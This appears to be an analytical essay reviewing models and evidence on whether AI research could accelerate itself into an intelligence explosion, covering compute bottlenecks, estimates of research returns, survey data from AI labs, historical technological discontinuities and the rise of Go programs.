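Infinite growth in a finite time is possible on paper if the rounds of improvement get shorter fast enough. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

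Ord proves that singular growth in this setting requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the gains add up to an infinite one. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times add up to infinity, so growth is never singular, even if capability rises by a vastly larger factor in every generation. If generation n instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is almost the same, the total is finite and growth can be singular even with small and shrinking gains.

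The total time in that second case is about a hundred years, however, so singular growth can still be far too slow for a FOOM. If each round instead adds an amount proportional to the square of the current capability, growth is very fast but not singular. It is doubly exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. Ord's result removes the infinity from the standard model but doesn't limit how much progress might happen in a year.

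A minimum generation time matters more if each round improves the AI by roughly the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible. Growth then speeds up while automation shortens the loop, settles into a faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as the AI approaches some ceiling. How fast the middle phase is depends on which loop one considers:

- Replacing the current method of printing the most advanced chips might take decades.
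- Designing a better initial training process takes months.
- Rewriting the scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work, can take seconds.

The quickest loops improve only a small part of the whole, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

Training is the most important time-consuming step. Forethought expects more efficient methods to shorten training runs, and Chan and colleagues note that developers can keep improving an existing model after its main training instead of starting again. Both can reduce the delay, but both involve a trade-off. For example, a company can use a doubling of training efficiency to finish in half the time or to train a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

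### When compute runs short

AI researchers still need chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore replace labour in the standard model with a combination of labour and research compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1, perhaps because more careful researchers can learn the same from fewer experiments. They are complements if σ is below 1, for example if every promising idea needs a large test.

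Take a case where labour and compute start out equal and count equally, and the AI workforce then grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same. Effective research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and not quite twofold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, even an infinite workforce could only double it. This changes the condition for a software explosion:

| Labour and compute are | σ | Condition for accelerating growth |
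|---|---|---|
| substitutes | above 1 | r above 1 |
| in between | exactly 1 | r above 1 divided by labour's weight (above 2 if labour and compute count equally) |
| complements | below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

The condition for complements, that ideas get easier to find, is very hard to meet. It would mean that a fixed team of people would already be making faster and faster progress without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

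Still, complementarity rules out only acceleration that continues indefinitely. The possible size of a temporary burst depends heavily on σ. In the same example, unlimited labour can at most double research effort if σ is 0.5, but can multiply it by up to 512 if σ is 0.9. To argue from this bottleneck against a short, intense burst, a sceptic has to show that σ is well below 1 and stays there when AI researchers look for ways to experiment with fewer resources.

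How compute is measured also matters. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more chips. Better algorithms don't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion. With the same company data, labour and compute look like substitutes in one version and complements in the other. Chan and colleagues consider the question open, because small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases and might get better at it.

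A shortage of compute could also limit how useful good ideas are once researchers have found them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only up to a level set by the available compute, and progress would then stop until someone built more data centres. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their companies kept making the runs larger. If compute were fixed, researchers might look for different algorithms.

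Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. A shortage would matter less in mathematics and programming, where AI can learn from its own attempts once they have been checked. This is partly true of AI research too, because an AI can change code, run it and see whether the result improves. Biology often requires slower and more expensive physical experiments, so a lack of data might hold back progress there more than it holds back AI's improvement of itself.

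### More researchers and better researchers

In the standard model, improving an AI researcher is the same as running more copies of it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is questionable, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the standard model were right, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

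Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, all necessary to some degree. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI gets done on them per unit of compute. A software explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour can raise output to at most ten times what people could do unaided, as in Thorstad's example of the computer program. If tasks can partly substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is a hundred times. In both cases, progress can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks.

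If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which makes better use of them, but total research labour doesn't grow. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows. Efficiency gains play the same role as population growth in Jones's model, because they are the only source of additional researchers.

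Tadepalli gives efficiency and capability separate versions of r. For efficiency, r is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling set by the human tasks doubles. Both have to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating, because the lower one determines how progress changes in the long run. If r were 1.5 for efficiency and 0.7 for capability, progress would fade.

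In some models, an explosion doesn't require full automation. People always have some tasks left in Tadepalli's model, but their share of the tasks can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. The result depends on the human share shrinking towards zero. If 1% of the tasks stayed beyond AI for good, acceleration would eventually have to end, although with an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling would be 10,000 times the output of people alone.

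Tadepalli's model omits the compute that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also omits two things that could make an explosion easier: the complete automation of research, and AI that is better than any person at judging which ideas are worth trying ("research taste"). The model would count such an AI only as a more efficient worker on the task of choosing research directions.

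### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop runs only through the narrow ones. AI might therefore speed up its own development by getting better and better at writing efficient code and designing training runs, while making ordinary progress at running a laboratory or negotiating a contract.

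They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, because AI can quickly check its own work in software, games and mathematics. A narrow acceleration could still become broad. For instance, an AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn a new subject from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

Even within AI research, the loop might improve only some parts. Suppose that a training run has two stages, each using half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Progress is fast at first, but even if that stage came to need no compute, the whole run would still need half as much as before. Some methods also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs on the chips achieves 50% of the hardware's theoretical performance, it can become at most twice as fast.

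Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A growth spurt can satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts, because the condition depends only on the loop's current strength. Someone who measured the loop halfway through a growth spurt might conclude that an explosion had begun, even though the spurt would soon end.

Ord also points out that some measures of AI can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but it has only reached 100% accuracy on those tasks. Unlimited software efficiency would be far more powerful, yet Ord doubts that it would make current types of AI good at work where no clear test shows which answers are better. A model of efficiency alone therefore can't establish that a FOOM would happen.

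### Which results depend on the model

All of these models require AI to add to research capacity faster than research gets harder, but none requires a sudden technical breakthrough. Forethought stresses that its argument relies only on ordinary software improvements feeding back into research, so even an explosion could begin without a discontinuity.

Many of the other results depend on particular assumptions. Growth is singular only if the improvement loop becomes arbitrarily short. Whether fixed compute stops the acceleration depends on σ and on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The standard model starts with full automation, while in Tadepalli's model full automation never happens.

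The form of the equation is also an assumption. Economists use powers of A largely because they are convenient, and have tested such models mainly on growth of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues warn that the equations break down at the extreme, because they imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in a finite time, even though researchers have to solve some problems one after another and chips can run only so fast. As with chess ratings, the choice of scale for A also matters. It partly determines whether AI is improving "faster than exponentially", but Ord shows that growth that reaches infinity in a finite time still does so on a logarithmic scale.

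The software models also describe either a single developer or the whole field, and leave out rivals who copy methods, hire away staff or buy up the chips. They therefore can't show whether an explosion would stay within one company, as it would have to in a FOOM.

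## Estimates of how strong the feedback loop is

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on r, the returns to research effort, and on how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves. Researchers can so far estimate both only roughly. Current estimates put r somewhat above 1, so progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Today's feedback loop seems to have, at best, a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Plausible changes to the data could reverse either result.

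### Evidence from other fields

Economists have better data on older technologies. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with progress in fields including agriculture, drug development and computer hardware. It found that maintaining the same rate of progress took more and more research.

That doesn't settle the matter for AI, whose research workforce could grow much faster. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. If AI did all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the AI workforce 100-fold in months or years.

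Values of r from other fields also don't transfer directly to AI. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. In a software explosion, only the labour grows, and r is lower when the other inputs stay fixed.

Ideas are probably getting harder to find in AI too. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated this using a model of self-improvement, and found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Their finding makes an explosion less likely, but r could still be above or below 1.

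### Estimates of r for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. They measured research labour by counting the different people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the dividing line. The 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals extend below the dividing line, so the data for those subfields are also consistent with progress that fades.

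Chan and colleagues calculated what the central estimates would imply after full automation. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. They started from the recent pace of software progress, at which training efficiency doubles roughly every 4.5 months. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at the current pace would take about five weeks. Reaching that speed would require software about 500 times as efficient as at the start. The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that there is no shortage of compute or data.

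The average λ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though they would probably duplicate some of each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would only stretch the 17 months to about 23. The more serious worry is that the estimate may credit researchers with progress that more compute made possible, because researchers and compute grew together over the period. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would then be lower if compute stayed fixed.

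Other errors could go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out better scaffolding and the improvements that developers make after the initial training. They also use training efficiency, although the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running the AI. The price of running an AI at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware became cheaper. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the efficiency of running AI.

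Counting authors is also crude. If the count leaves out neighbouring fields whose ideas drive progress, and those fields grew at a different rate from the subfield, the estimate of r will be wrong.

### Today's loop: 15% required, 9% estimated

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the research. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

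1. **The return to research.** Algorithms for initial training have become about three times as efficient each year. Research staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled each year. One doubling of research effort has therefore gone with about one doubling of efficiency, so the return is 1.
2. **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** Across past models, each doubling of training compute has gone with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points, or 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase (2.72 is the base of natural logarithms). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
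3. **The extra research effort from each ECI point.** They had almost no direct evidence on this, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself.

The feedback loop sustains itself if each point the AI gains adds about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5) to research effort, compounding continuously. Suppose research effort doubles. Efficiency then doubles too, and the AI gains 4.5 points, which is enough to double research effort again. If each point adds less than that, every round is weaker than the last. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

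Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual figure by starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about 48% instead of doubling it, so the loop has about 56% of the strength it needs.

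The fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It also describes people's own work, and labour is only one input to research. The two halves of the calculation don't quite match either, because the survey appeared in the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, but say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

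Correcting these problems would mostly lower the 9% figure. But that figure is an average over more than a year, and the loop's current strength depends on how much the latest gains in capability help researchers. Cunningham and colleagues expect this benefit to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Newer data point the same way. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12-fold on average, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, a doubling meets the 15% threshold if the new model scores less than about 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. But these figures are employees' own impressions from informal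 polls and interviews, and the gain in total research effort would be smaller.

### Why the two results don't conflict

An r above 1 and a loop that is too weak can both be right, because r describes research after full automation and the 9% describes research today. One formula covers both:

strength of the loop = r × (percentage rise in research effort when efficiency rises by 1%)

When AI does all the research, the term in brackets is 1 in the standard model, so the loop's strength depends only on r. The 9% estimate puts the term at about 0.56 today. If r is 1.39, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' average λ to their average β, the loop's strength is about 0.78. At that strength, progress would fade if companies stopped adding people and compute.

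The comparison is loose, because Ho and Whitfill count only people as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental compute. Still, it shows that the loop can cross the threshold without a rise in r if AI takes over more of the research and compute doesn't become the bottleneck.

### How fast algorithms improve

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues took their threefold annual gain from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied initial training. Two later estimates cover the whole development process. *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the gain at 3.5-fold a year, and *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) puts it at tenfold.

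Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, found that the rate of algorithmic progress in initial training depends on the size of the training run, from about 1.5-fold a year in small runs to 2.5-fold in the largest. The table shows how each estimate changes the threshold if research effort triples every year and the other inputs stay the same.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Return to research | Extra research effort required per ECI point |
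|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest runs | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| Ho | 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With Ho's figure, 9% per point would already be enough. But this isn't good evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used internally to run AI models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

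The difference between small and large runs is a problem for all of these estimates. Over seven years, a gain of 1.5-fold a year compounds to about 17-fold, and 2.5-fold a year to about 610-fold. One reason for the gap is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in runs with a lot of compute and relatively small ones in runs with little.

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by attributing to algorithms any gain in capability that compute doesn't explain. But if an algorithm helps mainly in large runs, part of that gain is due to companies' growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against the usual method as conclusive, but that evidence also undermines their own assumption that doubling efficiency raises ECI by as much as doubling compute.

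Past rates may therefore overstate how fast algorithms would improve if compute stayed fixed.

### Naam's larger gap

The writer Ramez Naam, an optimist about most technologies, said in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cited a model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

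If the return to research and the 6.5 stay the same, a gap of 5 to 10 means that each ECI point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, rather than 9%. So the disagreement could be about the third quantity, which has almost no direct evidence. There are at least two ways to get from 9% to Naam's range, though Naam may have reached it differently.

One adjustment is to account for uplift applying only to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has that weight in research, a fourfold uplift over 16 points adds about 3% per point. A twofold uplift, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, adds about 1.5%.

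The other method starts from spending rather than surveys. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older data that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. They multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers to get the effect on total research effort, assuming that the company divides its budget sensibly. Nobody outside the companies knows that share. If it were 10%, each ECI point would add 1.5% to 3% to total research effort.

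By the spending method, the gap might close if the whole research budget went on running AI, because each point would then add 15% to 30%, which is roughly at or above the threshold. The share spent on running AI has been rising. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that comes to about $150,000 a year, which is probably still a small share of a budget that also pays for salaries and experiments.

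Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also argues that full automation would not remove diminishing returns, but estimates of r already include them. His evidence on large groups of AI agents is a stronger objection. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents solves many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, and the gains may stop altogether. If AI research is like this, doubling the number of AI researchers adds far less than the standard model assumes. He says there is less experimental data on this than one would like.

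### Whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company tends to buy more compute per employee, and σ measures the size of this response. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the company buys 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

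The baseline version gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. The version that counts near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the company's largest models, gives a σ of −0.10. In the model, σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

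Compute remains a tight bottleneck even on a generous reading of the second result. Given the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, σ could be as high as about 0.7. At that value, an unlimited AI workforce could raise research effort only about sixfold if labour and compute start out equal and count equally.

The versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. The price of a single calculation fell sharply relative to wages, while the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers behave this way when two things are substitutes and one gets cheaper. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of running an experiment close to their size rose relative to wages. By this measure, the companies spent a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without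 it.

Neither version is clearly right. The baseline is based on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed the result completely.

The second version has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio of research to training compute from one press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (You, 2025) later estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, though the two sources may define research differently. A ratio that was wrong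 by the same factor throughout would not affect σ, but one that changed over time would.

### The data that would settle the numbers

AI companies could supply most of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like to see, and each item bears on a particular number:

- For the return to research, companies could publish the training compute of their models since 2024 and their research spending over time, split between staff, experiments and the running of AI for research.
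- For the extra research effort per ECI point, they could run randomised trials in which some researchers work with a more capable model than others. How well AI does on real training problems by itself would also help.
- To separate the effects of algorithms and compute, they could measure algorithmic efficiency in training runs of several sizes.
- For σ, they could give research teams random amounts of labour and compute. This is expensive, so a cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

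*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, says that OpenAI has begun to publish detailed internal data and that Google has started to follow. Anthropic has published less. METR reported in November that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress. But the AI commentator Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

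ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's two reasons for the redactions: the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and publishing them might show other companies how to go faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. McCandlish's second reason is a valid concern about publishing a detailed account of which methods work. It applies much less to a breakdown of spending, which would show how strong the loop is without revealing those methods.

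## The record of sudden jumps in technology and in AI

Much of the data on AI's feedback loop is secret, but the history of other technologies and most AI test scores are public. Technologies sometimes advance in a single jump by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. Such jumps are uncommon and usually affect one narrow measure, and none of the well-documented ones came from a technology improving itself. Nobody has documented a jump of that size in AI, though the broadest measures show that progress since 2024 has been roughly twice as fast as before.

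### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies the likely course of AI, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and revised its results until 2021. Its researchers collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day.

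AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In a worked example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it exceeded 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it remarkable.

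*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Another five caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too noisy or sparse for this to mean much. About 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. The table gives five of the ten events, followed by the project's two cases from AI.

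| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | about 400 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | about 350 years |
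| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 years |
| Best chess program, 2008 | Elo rating | 4 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Share of images a program labels wrongly | under 10 years |

AlexNet was the neural network that persuaded most AI researchers to adopt the approach. It was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was just two years long.

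The 32% is too high for technology in general because the researchers were looking for jumps, and AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled to study jumps. It counts 12 "big" jumps, or 24%, and guesses that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 8%. These are one person's judgments, based mostly on encyclopaedia entries. The guess of a third has some support, since AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies and confirmed jumps in three.

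Perhaps one technology in ten makes a large, robust jump at some point in its history, but the chance in any given year is only about one in a thousand by both counts.

It would be a mistake to use that as the probability of an intelligence explosion, partly because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, which makes them look small in any field that already moves fast. Chan and colleagues would call five years' worth of AI progress in six months an intelligence explosion, but AI Impacts' method would record it as a jump of four and a half years, which is too small to make its list. The post on the 50 technologies also concedes that its estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

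### Why some technologies jumped

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives slowly improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump. They used a newly discovered source of energy. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on developing them. By the time scientists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb with half that mass would not work.

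AI shares at most some of these features. Good's argument and Yudkowsky's reactor analogy both depend on AI having something like a critical mass, which is disputed. Spending on AI is enormous, but it has grown publicly over many years, so a sudden rush of money is less likely to produce a jump than it was in 1942.

Even nuclear weapons didn't jump on every measure. They were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power, though AI Impacts describes the evidence on cost as weak. This fits the wider data, in which the 16 measures of a product's features, such as the height of a building, averaged 4.6 jumps each, including doubtful cases, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. Grace found no jumps in the three measures of overall value. Three measures are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a single AI ability is more likely to jump than the overall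 usefulness of AI.

Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and crossing the Atlantic required a range of some 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until 1919, when they could finally fly far enough and the record jumped by years of progress at once.

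Someone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missiles. A threshold can therefore cause a jump in one measure that people could have predicted years earlier from related measures.

The size of a jump depends on which trend one assumes. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a singular curve, meaning one that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes did not keep following it. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, lost money for years, and apparently remained the largest ship in the world for about four decades. A singular trend may therefore fit the past well until some limit stops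 the growth.

Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and that faster progress may matter more than the jump itself.

### The rise of humans

Supporters of FOOM often cite human evolution because it is the only known case in which general intelligence increased greatly. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor a few million years ago. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on much the same plan, yet only humans have taken over the planet. In 2008 Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold, beyond which a few small changes make a mind enormously more powerful.

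Christiano replies, in a passage quoted at length in the forum post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, that evolution was not selecting for the ability to produce technology. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees better at science or at passing on knowledge could therefore lie unused for millions of years. Once selection favoured those abilities, they improved quickly. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the simple improvements as they go along. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares the human case with early aviation, where few people were working on the problem until a sudden burst of effort brought large gains.

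*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds this plausible but not fully convincing. One reason is that culture may have its own threshold. If each generation has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten generations on average, compared with about twenty at 95%. A modest gain in the ability to learn can therefore make accumulated knowledge far more valuable, which would produce a fast rise even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

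People also overlook simple things. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about an early type of network. Developers also can't always train directly for what they want, so they may train on tasks that are easy to score and hope the skills carry over. A useful ability might then appear as abruptly, and with as little planning, as it did in evolution. The post shifts its estimate only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

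Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy with human evolution altogether. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small changes in inherited traits pass to the next generation. Human culture preserved much more of this learning, which produced a huge gain that had been out of reach. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, since they can copy a trained network or train a new one on its output. If preserving learning was the main cause of the human leap, AI has already had most of the benefit.

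I think the replies are right that we can't predict a sudden leap in AI from evolution, but they don't refute the weaker conclusion that small changes to a mind can have very large effects on what it can do. The human case is also poor evidence for FOOM's mechanism, because humans did not take over by redesigning their brains, and the process took far longer than months.

### The sudden rise of Go programs

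Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, is the closest thing to a precedent in AI. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and passed the human level after three days of playing against itself. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

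Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. Hanson had expected useful AI to depend on a lot of accumulated knowledge and on components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, had a simpler design than its predecessor, and came from a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them. Yudkowsky stressed that this had happened without any self-improvement, and admitted that he would have lost money betting against such a fast rise.

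The rise was less sudden than it looked. Just before the match with Lee, Brundage pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program had used. In DeepMind's tests, extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. With a single graphics chip, it would have been only slightly better than its best rivals. Its team of 15 to 20 people was also unusually large. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the existing trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. The experts who thought it was a decade away were relying on intuition.

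Better methods clearly mattered as well as hardware, because AlphaGo Zero later beat the earlier versions while running on just four of Google's AI chips. But Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited free practice, and few parts of the economy have all three. Go is also a single task, while Hanson's claim was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a very broad range of tasks.

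AlphaGo Zero got better at Go by playing itself, but people had written its learning procedure, which stayed the same throughout training. Getting better at Go didn't make the program any better at designing Go programs, so its training wasn't recursive self-improvement, although the two are easy to confuse.

### El Louadi's objection from the record

Even if technologies sometimes jump, El Louadi can still object that AI has produced no example of the intelligence explosion Good described, after sixty years and hundreds of billions of dollars. He also argues that experiments in self-improvement have brought modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people choose the goal, the data and which parts may change even when a system trains against itself. If AI were taking over its own development, he argues, each improvement should need less human effort and less compute,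 but companies are spending more and more. He concludes that six decades without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe, which he ranks below harms that people can already observe.

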